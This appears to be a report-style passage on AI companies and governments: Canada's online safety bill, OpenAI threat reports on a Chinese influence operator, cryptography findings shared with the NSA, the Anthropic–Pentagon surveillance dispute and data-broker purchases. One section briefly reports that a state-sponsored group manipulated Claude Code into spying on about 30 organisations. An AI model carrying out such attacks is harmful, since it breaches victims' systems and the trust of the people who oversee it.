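Canada's government introduced the Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, in June 2026. The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission to regulate social media and large chatbot services, but it would not require companies to report threats to the police. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, had asked for such a requirement after the shooting and complained that the bill lacked one, according to Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

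Under the bill's text, as published by the Parliament of Canada, the commission would have to issue guidelines on when companies "should notify" the RCMP about content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This is a lower threshold than OpenAI's "imminent and credible risk", and a company that followed it would probably report many more people. The bill also states that companies do not have to search proactively for harmful content.

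A chatbot company would have to tell the commission its criteria, if any, for notifying the police, how many notifications it made, which agencies received them and in what circumstances. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* describes this as a duty to disclose policies and statistics rather than a duty to report incidents. When a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, the chatbot would also have to break off the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service with a person available. That could help someone in distress without involving the police.

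Some critics think the bill would increase reporting anyway. An opinion article in the Epoch Times warns that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue would push companies to do more than the law requires. The guidelines could have a similar effect without any penalty, because a company that ignored them would be easy to sue for negligence after an attack.

Canada's constitution also protects people against unreasonable searches, under section 8 of the Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists section 8 among the rights the bill may affect. Much will depend on regulations that do not exist yet, and Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, criticises the government for leaving dozens of important questions to them.

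The bill reached a House of Commons committee in the autumn, and hearings began in November. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) predicted changes after the responsible minister, Marc Miller, testified. Lawmakers could add the reporting requirement that British Columbia wants. The bill would also make companies disclose how many times they notified the police, and lawmakers could add a requirement to disclose how many of those notifications proved to be false alarms, which the provisions on notifications do not include.

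## What AI companies learn about governments

AI companies search their users' chats for spies and propagandists as well as for people planning violence. They publish some of the cases in threat reports, which often name the state or group the company holds responsible. These reports are the clearest evidence that a chatbot company can learn what a government wants to hide.

### A Chinese operator's status reports

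In mid-October 2025 a ChatGPT user asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. She had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. The plan included hostile comments about her, complaints to Japanese politicians from people posing as foreign residents, and posts meant to stir up anger over living costs and American tariffs. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

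OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) linked a ChatGPT account to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. This person used ChatGPT mainly to edit reports on "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad. The reports mentioned 300 operators in one province, similar teams in others and more than 100 tactics. Some of these tactics, such as making false accusations to a suspect's employer or landlord, resembled those of the Stasi.

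OpenAI got these papers because someone wanted help with the wording. A foreign intelligence service would normally have to recruit an insider or break into a network to get papers like them.

OpenAI's investigators then looked for traces of the operations on the public internet.

| What the user's reports described | What OpenAI found in public |
|---|---|
| A new hashtag attacking Takaichi | The hashtag on several platforms from late October 2025, with very small audiences |
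| A false announcement that the dissident Jie Lijian had died | A 2023 Voice of America report on fake obituaries and gravestones |
| A website exposing personal details of more than 20 dissidents | A site with the same unusual name in its logo |
| Fake Bluesky accounts in dissidents' names | Five accounts imitating one dissident, all created on the same day |
| 300 operators in one province | No public evidence |
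| Officers posing as US immigration officials to warn a dissident | No public evidence |

The matches make it very likely that the user had inside knowledge of real operations. But they do not show that every claim was true, and an official reporting to superiors has reasons to exaggerate. Some of the results were modest. By the user's own count, fewer than 150 of the unit's more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms received over 300 shares or comments.

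OpenAI did not explain how it connected the account to law enforcement. One clue is that in 2024 it had tied the website to Spamouflage, a propaganda network that Meta had attributed to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. In another case, OpenAI relied partly on usage metadata and writing style. A group of accounts posing as a Hong Kong consultancy asked about American officials and federal buildings. The users wrote in the simplified characters common in mainland China and worked mostly during mainland office hours. Both patterns are useful evidence, but a careful impostor could fake them.

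Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, rejected the accusation, saying she did "not see any basis" for it, according to Savov's *OpenAI says ChatGPT refused to help Chinese influence operations*. OpenAI briefed reporters and published its findings, but did not say whether it had warned the Japanese government or the dissidents.

### An espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered a campaign in which its own product did much of the spying, whereas the Chinese user had written about operations that mostly took place elsewhere. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group manipulated Claude Code into attacking about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government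 agencies. Some of the break-ins succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025).

Anthropic could follow the attacker's instructions to the victims, some of whom may not have noticed anything, whereas investigators usually start with a victim and work back to the attacker. It banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations and shared its findings with government agencies and industry partners, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*.

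Outsiders could check much less than in the Takaichi case. Anthropic did not name the victims or publish the technical traces, such as server addresses, that other companies could have looked for in their own systems. Some security researchers complained about this at the time. Publishing more might have embarrassed victims or helped other attackers, but without those details the public has to rely on Anthropic's word that a state was behind the campaign.

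Such investigations have since become routine. Malpedia, a German catalogue of malicious software, lists 37 group codes beside the threat report that Anthropic published in September 2026. Some of these groups may not work for governments.

### Compared with signals intelligence

Signals intelligence is what an agency such as the NSA learns by intercepting communications. An analyst chooses a target, then collects what that target sends and receives. OpenAI learned about the Chinese operator without choosing a target, because the operator used ChatGPT. It also saw things that an interception might miss, such as a plan still being drafted and the request that ChatGPT refused.

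But OpenAI could see only the chat. It could not get into the user's email account to find out who received the finished status report or what they replied, as the NSA often can. A chat can also reveal a plan without showing whether anyone carried it out. Another user in OpenAI's report, linked to the Russian propaganda network Rybar, worked on proposals for political interference in Africa with a budget of up to $600,000. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched them. An intelligence agency would use other sources to try to find out whether the proposals went ahead, whereas OpenAI could only search the public internet.

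AI companies and intelligence agencies also use discoveries differently. An agency that could read a rival's internal reports would usually keep quiet so that it could go on reading them. OpenAI closed the account and made the case public, which ended its access. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) quotes Ben Nimmo, the principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence and investigations team, as saying the case had "revealed a lot about China's strategy". The dissidents and the Japanese public could read the evidence within months, whereas intelligence often stays secret for decades.

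However, OpenAI chooses which cases to publish. Its policy team promoted the findings in a newsletter, *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*, and a company that wants government customers benefits from appearing to defend democracies. The Chinese case has good public support, so this is no reason to doubt it. But readers cannot tell what OpenAI found and left out, or whether it would treat an operation by an American ally the same way. In at least one reassuring precedent, OpenAI exposed a campaign by STOIC, a political marketing firm in Israel, in May 2024.

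The companies also learn mainly about careless states. According to the Chinese user, teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, Chinese models that anyone can download and run on their own computers. OpenAI doesn't see what people type into those models. Other governments learn from each threat report not to draft their secrets in ChatGPT, so this source of knowledge may shrink as the companies publicise it.

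### The cryptography findings

AI companies can also make discoveries that affect the security of every government's secrets. They test whether their models can break cryptography, the mathematical methods that keep bank passwords, diplomatic messages and other data private. They do this partly so that defenders can learn of a weakness before attackers do.

At first Anthropic published what it found. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a cipher used almost everywhere. Neither attack affected systems in use. Outsiders could easily check the HAWK attack by running it for a few hours against a weaker version of the system and seeing whether it recovered the keys. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), on a cryptography blog, explains that the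 AES result was harder to check. A computer can verify a formal proof, but a human expert still has to confirm that the theorem means what it should.

The companies handled their next discoveries very differently. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods, the exact dates of the discoveries or the names of the affected systems.

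Three days earlier, the NSA and two other US agencies had mentioned the discoveries, saying that AI companies had disclosed findings that affected some cryptography in current use but did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA separately told operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The newer methods, called post-quantum cryptography, use different mathematics and are meant to withstand future quantum computers. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, called such an NSA warning "quite rare" in an interview for *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026).

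Outsiders have had to work from hints, several of which Soghoian (2026) collected in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the secret finding might be a way to attack common elliptic curves without a quantum computer. Much of today's web encryption is based on the mathematics of these curves. Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable that one such curve, P-256, was "broken".

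Cryptographers call a system broken once someone finds an attack faster than the designers thought possible, even if the attack is still far too slow to use. So Schneier's source does not necessarily contradict the experts in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) similarly reported that the labs had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

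### The NSA's request to stop

According to VandeHei, the labs and the Trump administration had been talking privately since the summer. He wrote that the findings alarmed the NSA, that the administration asked the labs to pause this research, and that it was unclear whether all of them did. One fear was that China might steal the work. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post, cited two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One of them said Anthropic paused in October, and Google's work nearly stopped in November.

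The sources also said the NSA was considering several rules. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, companies would limit what customers could do, and the NSA would see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

The companies' public positions differ slightly from this account. The joint statement does not mention a pause and cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. But Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to make the decisions about code-breaking research.

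VandeHei compared the NSA's wider review of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime", and approved of it. There is a good case for quiet cooperation when publicity could help an attacker, but secrecy also kept outsiders from judging whether the telegraph companies still had good reasons to help with Project SHAMROCK. In the present case the companies shared mathematics rather than their customers' messages, which makes the cooperation much easier to justify. The NSA's proposed first look would be harder to defend, because the agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones and could use a weakness against others before anyone had fixed it.

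An AI company that discovers how to break a code can't use the method for spying unless it also has the coded messages. The NSA has spent decades collecting foreign communications, while Anthropic would have to start intercepting them, which would be a serious crime. Anthropic's discovery was therefore probably worth more to the NSA than to the company itself.

### How the government decides whether to disclose a flaw

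The US government has faced a version of this problem for years with ordinary software. If the NSA finds an unknown flaw in a phone's operating system, it can tell the manufacturer, which makes everyone safer, or keep the flaw secret and use it to spy. The government makes that choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Its public charter, the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, dates from November 2017 and gives priority to the public's interest in cybersecurity.

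1. An agency that learns of a flaw submits it to a secretariat if the flaw is newly discovered and not publicly known. Wiley Connect's *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws* sets out this test. The secretariat has been part of the NSA since the process began.
2. Officials from several agencies weigh four sets of interests. In the summary by CIO Dive, these are defence, commerce, international partnerships, and the needs of intelligence, law enforcement and operations.
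3. They decide whether to tell the company that makes the product or to keep the flaw secret. They can also choose something in between, such as limiting which agencies may use it.
4. The government reports on the process to Congress every year. Agencies can seek exceptions through the National Security Council, as Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* notes.

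This process has had critics from the start. According to the privacy organisation EPIC, a presidential review group felt in 2013 that the government was disclosing too few flaws, and concluded that it should disclose them unless it had a clear national security need to keep them secret. Criticism grew after it emerged that the NSA had known about a flaw in Windows. Hackers published the NSA's tool for exploiting that flaw in 2017, and criminals used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

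The process applies to government agencies, staff and contractors, as Crowell & Moring's *To Disclose or Not To Disclose* explains, so Anthropic and OpenAI did not have to use it for their own discoveries. It is not clear whether the government used it after they reported them. The process would suit these discoveries poorly, because a manufacturer can repair one faulty program within days, but a weakness in widely used mathematics forces thousands of organisations to replace their encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to new encryption in the first half of 2027. It is reasonable to withhold the details in the meantime.

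Keeping the weakness secret to exploit it would be much harder to justify. Two companies found weaknesses here independently, and a Chinese laboratory could do the same, whereas the government might hope to be the only one that knows about a flaw its own staff found. Soghoian also asks whether the NSA knew about the weaknesses before the companies did, which only people with access to classified information can answer. He wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak publicly, which would at least give outsiders someone to trust other than the code-breakers.

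### What officials type

Most of what a government might reveal to an AI company is much more routine than a propaganda plan or a broken code. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he often asked ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion, including on whether his government should do the complete opposite of what it planned. His office said he did not share sensitive information. Earlier that year *New Scientist* used Britain's freedom of information law to obtain the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on.

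As far as anyone knows, neither man gave away a secret. But a leader who asks for objections to a plan reveals that the plan exists and that some doubt remains, and foreign intelligence services work hard to learn both. Governments also send AI companies many messages. OpenAI said in January 2025 that more than 90,000 people at some 3,500 American federal, state and local agencies had sent it over 18 million messages since the start of 2024, or about 200 per person.

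Some officials and contractors have uploaded material to ChatGPT that they should have kept inside the government. Politico reported in January 2026 that Madhu Gottumukkala, the acting head of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had put contracting documents marked "for official use only" into the public version of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. The documents were not classified. He had special permission to use ChatGPT, which most of his department could not use, and the uploads triggered alerts from the government's security software. In Australia, a contractor for the New South Wales government uploaded a spreadsheet in March 2025 that contained personal details of up to 3,000 people from a housing programme for flood victims.

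In both cases, the only known harm was the disclosure itself. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's staff read the files or that anyone else obtained them.

Governments have responded with bans and special versions of AI products. The US House of Representatives restricted its staff to the paid version of ChatGPT in 2023 and banned Microsoft's Copilot the next year. In January 2025 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Gov, which agencies can run in their own Microsoft cloud. Microsoft had already built a system for American intelligence agencies that is cut off from the internet, and military contracts set their own terms. If an agency controls the computers and the logs, the AI company may learn almost nothing from the agency's questions. But a special version protects only the officials who use it. An official who uses an ordinary account on a private phone has the same protection as any other customer.

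### DeepSeek and the Chinese state

The concern is greater when the company is based in a rival country. In January 2025, the free chatbot from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reached the top of the American app charts. DeepSeek's privacy policy said that it stored users' information, including their prompts, uploaded files and typing rhythms, on servers in China.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and lets intelligence agencies ask for that help. It also requires agencies to respect people's rights, and scholars disagree about how far the duty to cooperate extends. But unlike Yahoo in the United States, a Chinese company that wanted to refuse could not count on an independent court to hear its case.

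Several governments acted within weeks. Taiwan barred its public agencies from using DeepSeek at the end of January 2025, and Australia ordered it off government devices in early February. South Korean ministries, several American states and parts of the US federal government also blocked it, and the Czech Republic followed in July. Italy's data protection authority restricted the app for a different reason: DeepSeek had not explained how it handled Italians' personal data.

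The evidence that Chinese agencies actually read DeepSeek chats is much thinner than the evidence that they could.

- The Canadian security firm Feroot found code in DeepSeek's website that could send login information to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company. The Associated Press, which reported the finding, noted that researchers saw no such transfer when they tested logins in North America, though they could not rule it out for other users.
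- South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a company linked to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, without their consent. This shows careless or improper sharing with a business, not with a spy agency.
- In June 2025 an unnamed senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was sharing user information with China's surveillance apparatus and helping its military. The official did not publish evidence for the claim about users.
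- China's foreign ministry said that it had never required companies to collect or store data illegally. This is a weak denial, since Chinese law may permit what foreign officials fear.

Although this evidence does not show that DeepSeek is an arm of Chinese intelligence, a ban on official use is still reasonable, because a government does not need proof of spying to keep its drafts off a rival's servers. The risk of data collection also depends on how people use DeepSeek. The company publishes its models for anyone to download, and a ministry that runs one on its own computers sends no prompts to China, though it may still get biased answers or insecure code.

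### American companies seen from abroad

Foreign officials can make a similar argument about ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. American law lets the government demand foreigners' communications, under Section 702 for intelligence and the Stored Communications Act for criminal investigations. In 2018 Congress passed the CLOUD Act after Microsoft refused to hand over emails stored in Ireland. The Act makes clear that a provider under American jurisdiction must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. A European ministry therefore gains little protection from American investigators by having an American company store its chats in Frankfurt.

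At a French Senate hearing in June 2025, a senator asked Anton Carniaux, the legal director of Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent. He said he could not, but added that this had never happened.

The CLOUD Act did not remove the need for a warrant to obtain the contents of messages, and a company can challenge a demand that conflicts with foreign law, so European critics who call the Act a licence to spy are exaggerating. Foreign ministries have more reason to worry about Section 702, which requires no suspicion of a crime. Der Spiegel's 2013 report that American intelligence had monitored the mobile phone of Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, gives them another reason.

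However, there is no public case of an American agency obtaining a foreign official's chatbot conversations, or of an AI company using such conversations to gain an advantage over a government. This is weak reassurance, because a successful operation would stay secret. The NSA's PRISM programme ran for about six years before Edward Snowden revealed it. Still, the claim about AI companies and states currently rests on what the companies are able to learn. Beyond the threat reports, there is hardly any evidence of how they have used that information.

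### The move to domestic AI

Some governments do not want to wait for such evidence. In January 2025 India's finance ministry told its staff to avoid the American ChatGPT and the Chinese DeepSeek on office devices because of the risk to confidential documents. France has supported Mistral, the Paris company that makes Le Chat, and the French armed forces have signed an agreement to use its models. In September 2025 Swiss public universities released Apertus, a model that any agency can run itself and whose design and training data outsiders can examine.

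The risk of losing service is another motive. The United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, in February 2025, and the Associated Press later reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email. Microsoft said it had not cut off services to the court. That autumn the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German product. A government that relies on a foreign chatbot for daily work could face similar pressure, even if the company never reads its prompts.

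A "domestic" AI service can still rely on foreign companies. In 2025 the German software company SAP and OpenAI announced a service for Germany's public sector in which an SAP subsidiary would run OpenAI's models in German data centres, using Microsoft's cloud technology. This could keep prompts away from OpenAI if the subsidiary alone controls the logs and encryption keys. If OpenAI or Microsoft can still access them, hosting the service in Germany adds little protection. A ministry should therefore ask who can open the records and which government can order them to do so.

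Domestic AI also offers less to citizens than to states. If a French company replaces an American one, French officials no longer need to fear that the US government will read their drafts, but French citizens' conversations become easier for the French police to obtain. Smaller countries also have limited domestic options, as Kristersson's choice of one American and one French chatbot, rather than a Swedish one, shows.

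## The Anthropic and Pentagon dispute over mass surveillance

In early 2026 the US government decided that it could not rely on Anthropic, an American AI company, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude to analyze anything the government could lawfully collect or buy. It was not asking for the chats of Anthropic's customers.

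### From contract to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts what followed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), relying mostly on undisputed facts. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and in July it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

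Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. By January 2026 they allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. They had always banned "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", but Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the bans and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to them.

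In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on mass surveillance and autonomous killing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, that AI changed what surveillance could do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Anthropic also feared that Claude would collect more about Americans than its user intended, and thought it too unreliable for autonomous killing. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

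On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. When he met Amodei on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would either label the company a supply chain risk or obtain Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

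Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said that AI could undermine democratic values in a few cases. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and accused the company of trying to make the Pentagon "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

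### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. It accepted use for all lawful purposes and published extracts from the agreement that ruled out mass domestic surveillance. After critics called the wording vague, Sam Altman published an addition under which the Pentagon would not "intentionally" use OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data the Pentagon had bought.

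The OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak described the other terms in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*. The agreement bans using the models to direct lethal autonomous weapons, although Barak doubted anyone would have used a large cloud-based model to run a killer drone. For now, the agreement excludes the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, and OpenAI's leaders promised to announce any change. OpenAI can also install its own safeguards and send engineers to work with the Pentagon. Barak acknowledged that the terms do not rule out mass surveillance of foreigners.

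These limits look very similar to Anthropic's, yet the Pentagon signed with OpenAI and blacklisted Anthropic. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI accepted the principle of lawful use and presented its limits as consistent with existing law, while Anthropic wanted limits that would hold whatever the law allowed. The personal blog emptysqua.re accused OpenAI of pretending to have won promises that Anthropic had not. Outsiders cannot tell whether this is true because they have seen only extracts of the contract.

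The word "intentionally" is a weak point because an agency could search a huge file for foreign suspects and learn a great deal about Americans without meaning to. In 1973 the NSA used a similar excuse for collecting the messages of Americans on its watch lists. But if Barak is right about the safeguards and engineers, OpenAI has a better chance of noticing misuse than Anthropic had.

### Two designations and two rulings

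In American procurement law, a supply chain risk is roughly the danger that someone will sabotage or tamper with a product the government depends on. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the Pentagon applied the label under two laws. Anthropic therefore had to sue in two courts, and it filed both suits on 9 March.

| | Procurement law for military systems (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Supply chain security law of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
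|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Early decision | Blocked the designation on 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation on 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one, 25 September |
| View of the Pentagon's motive | It punished Anthropic for its criticism | It excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term |

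In San Francisco, Lin found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael, written after two of the three measures it was supposed to justify. The government had first claimed that Anthropic could access Claude after the Pentagon had installed it. By the time of the ruling, it had largely dropped that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining reason was a lack of trust in Anthropic, which officials linked to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

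Lin thought the government's conduct contradicted its fears about Anthropic. Days before calling the company a danger, Hegseth had threatened to declare it essential. The Pentagon kept negotiating afterwards, telling Anthropic "we are very close here", and the government was still discussing sensitive work involving the company's Mythos model when she ruled. Lin held that the government had retaliated against protected speech and denied Anthropic a fair hearing, but stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

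The Washington court was more deferential to the government from the start. In April it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic had presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

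Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the September opinion. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the 2018 law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, whatever their motive. He acknowledged Anthropic's statement that it had no remote switch, but said the company shapes each new version through training and the Pentagon could not use models "trapped in amber". Michael had also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's part in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding.

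Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", so she read "manipulate" as covering deception and subversion, not a supplier's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that the company replacing Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and being designated a security threat. Her reading is more convincing than the majority's because a saboteur hides what the product will do, whereas Anthropic announced its limits and offered to leave. The majority's concern about future versions is real, but it applies equally to OpenAI and every other company that updates its models.

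Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued the government could simply stop buying Claude if it did not meet the government's needs. Katsas answered that a complete break spared the Pentagon a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude.

The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in the government's favour in three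 major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The request was still pending in November.

### What "lawful use" includes

Neither ruling decided how the government may use AI to watch Americans. Michael said Anthropic's restriction was unnecessary because the law and Pentagon policy already bar mass surveillance. Writers at the legal site Just Security replied that this depends on the definition of surveillance, and that officials don't count information bought from data brokers as surveillance.

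Since Chatrie, police have generally needed a warrant to get location data from a company such as Google. But agencies have taken the view that warrant rules apply when they compel a company to disclose data, not when they pay a willing seller. A phone's movements typically reach them like this:

1. A weather, shopping or prayer app gets permission to use the phone's location. Code from a data company inside the app sends out the position with an advertising ID, a number that lets advertisers recognise the phone.
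2. When the app has space for an advertisement, an automated auction sends similar details to many possible buyers. Some keep the data even if they lose the auction.
3. Brokers combine data from thousands of apps and may add addresses, incomes and other details from public records and shops.
4. A contractor sells an agency access to the result. Staff can draw a circle on a map to find the phones that were there, or follow one phone over time.

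In 2020 the news site Motherboard reported that Muslim Pro, a popular prayer app, had sent users' locations to the broker X-Mode, which sold data to US military contractors. Users had agreed to share their locations so the app could work out prayer times and the direction of Mecca.

Data brokers also help agencies avoid the Stored Communications Act. The Act normally bars phone and internet companies from volunteering customer records to the government, but lets them give private buyers records that do not reveal what messages said. A broker not covered by the Act can then sell those records to the government. *FISA Reform Needs to Happen Now*, published by the Project On Government Oversight, calls this the "data broker loophole".

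Several agencies have acknowledged such purchases, often after questions from Senator Ron Wyden.

| Source and date | What it acknowledged |
|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency, January 2021 | It bought phone location data that included Americans' phones. It had let staff search the American part five times in two and a half years. |
| Advisers to the director of national intelligence, January 2022 (public in June 2023) | Intelligence agencies bought large amounts of personal data, some of it sensitive and covering nearly everyone. |
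| Homeland Security inspector general, September 2023 | Immigration, border and Secret Service staff used bought location data without following the department's privacy rules. |
| NSA, December 2023 (public in January 2024) | It bought records of internet connections, some of them entirely within the United States, but not the contents of messages. |

The advisers' report is the most revealing of these because the advisers were not critics of intelligence work. They observed that the government could never have forced billions of people to carry tracking devices, but that smartphones and other products had produced much the same result without compulsion. They warned that the data could be used for blackmail and harassment, and recommended that agencies begin by cataloguing what they bought. In 2024 the director's office adopted rules for the most sensitive data, but a later director can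 change them. The five searches at the Defense Intelligence Agency suggest that internal rules can restrain staff, at least while searching takes effort and requires a supervisor's approval.

### What AI adds

Older software could connect some of this data. If a phone is at the same house every night, property records may supply the owner's name. But purchased data comes in many formats and contains errors, so people had to decide which records belonged together and what they meant. A language model can do much of this work, and can add what it infers from the owner's public posts.

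The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, made this argument with the EFF, the libertarian Cato Institute and two other organisations in a brief supporting Anthropic in June. FIRE (2026) argued that a language model would let the Pentagon turn scattered data into comprehensive pictures of people's private lives, including their religious beliefs and sexual activities, on a mass scale. The brief cited experiments by Lermen and colleagues on identifying the people behind anonymous accounts, and noted that a judge on the secret surveillance court had admitted difficulty in getting full accounts of surveillance programmes. The groups argued that a company may reasonably insist on its own safeguards until Congress and the courts provide better ones.

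The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and others filed a separate brief that month. According to MLex's *ACLU, others support Anthropic's US challenge to security risk label* (2026), they wrote that government agencies "'lawfully' collect Americans' data in bulk", partly by buying it and partly through surveillance that no statute or court oversees. Scott (2026), in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, adds that agencies also collect Americans' messages incidentally under Section 702. An agency could analyse these messages together with location data it bought, although it obtained the two under different rules.

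The groups describe what the Pentagon could do, and there is no public evidence that it used Claude this way. But The Atlantic reported that in the final talks the Pentagon still wanted to use Anthropic's AI on bulk data about Americans, which might include search histories and questions put to chatbots. If that report is correct, the disagreement was about a use the Pentagon wanted. emptysqua.re points out that even if no official reads a profile, it stays on file and someone could read it later.

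### The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act

This bill would stop police and intelligence agencies from paying brokers for Americans' location data, communications records and other information from their phones and online accounts. To get the data, an agency would need the kind of court order it needs to get it from a phone or internet company. The bill would also restrict the use of data that a seller obtained by deception or by breaking a website's terms. It would probably cover a chatbot conversation that a browser tracker copied and a broker put up for sale.

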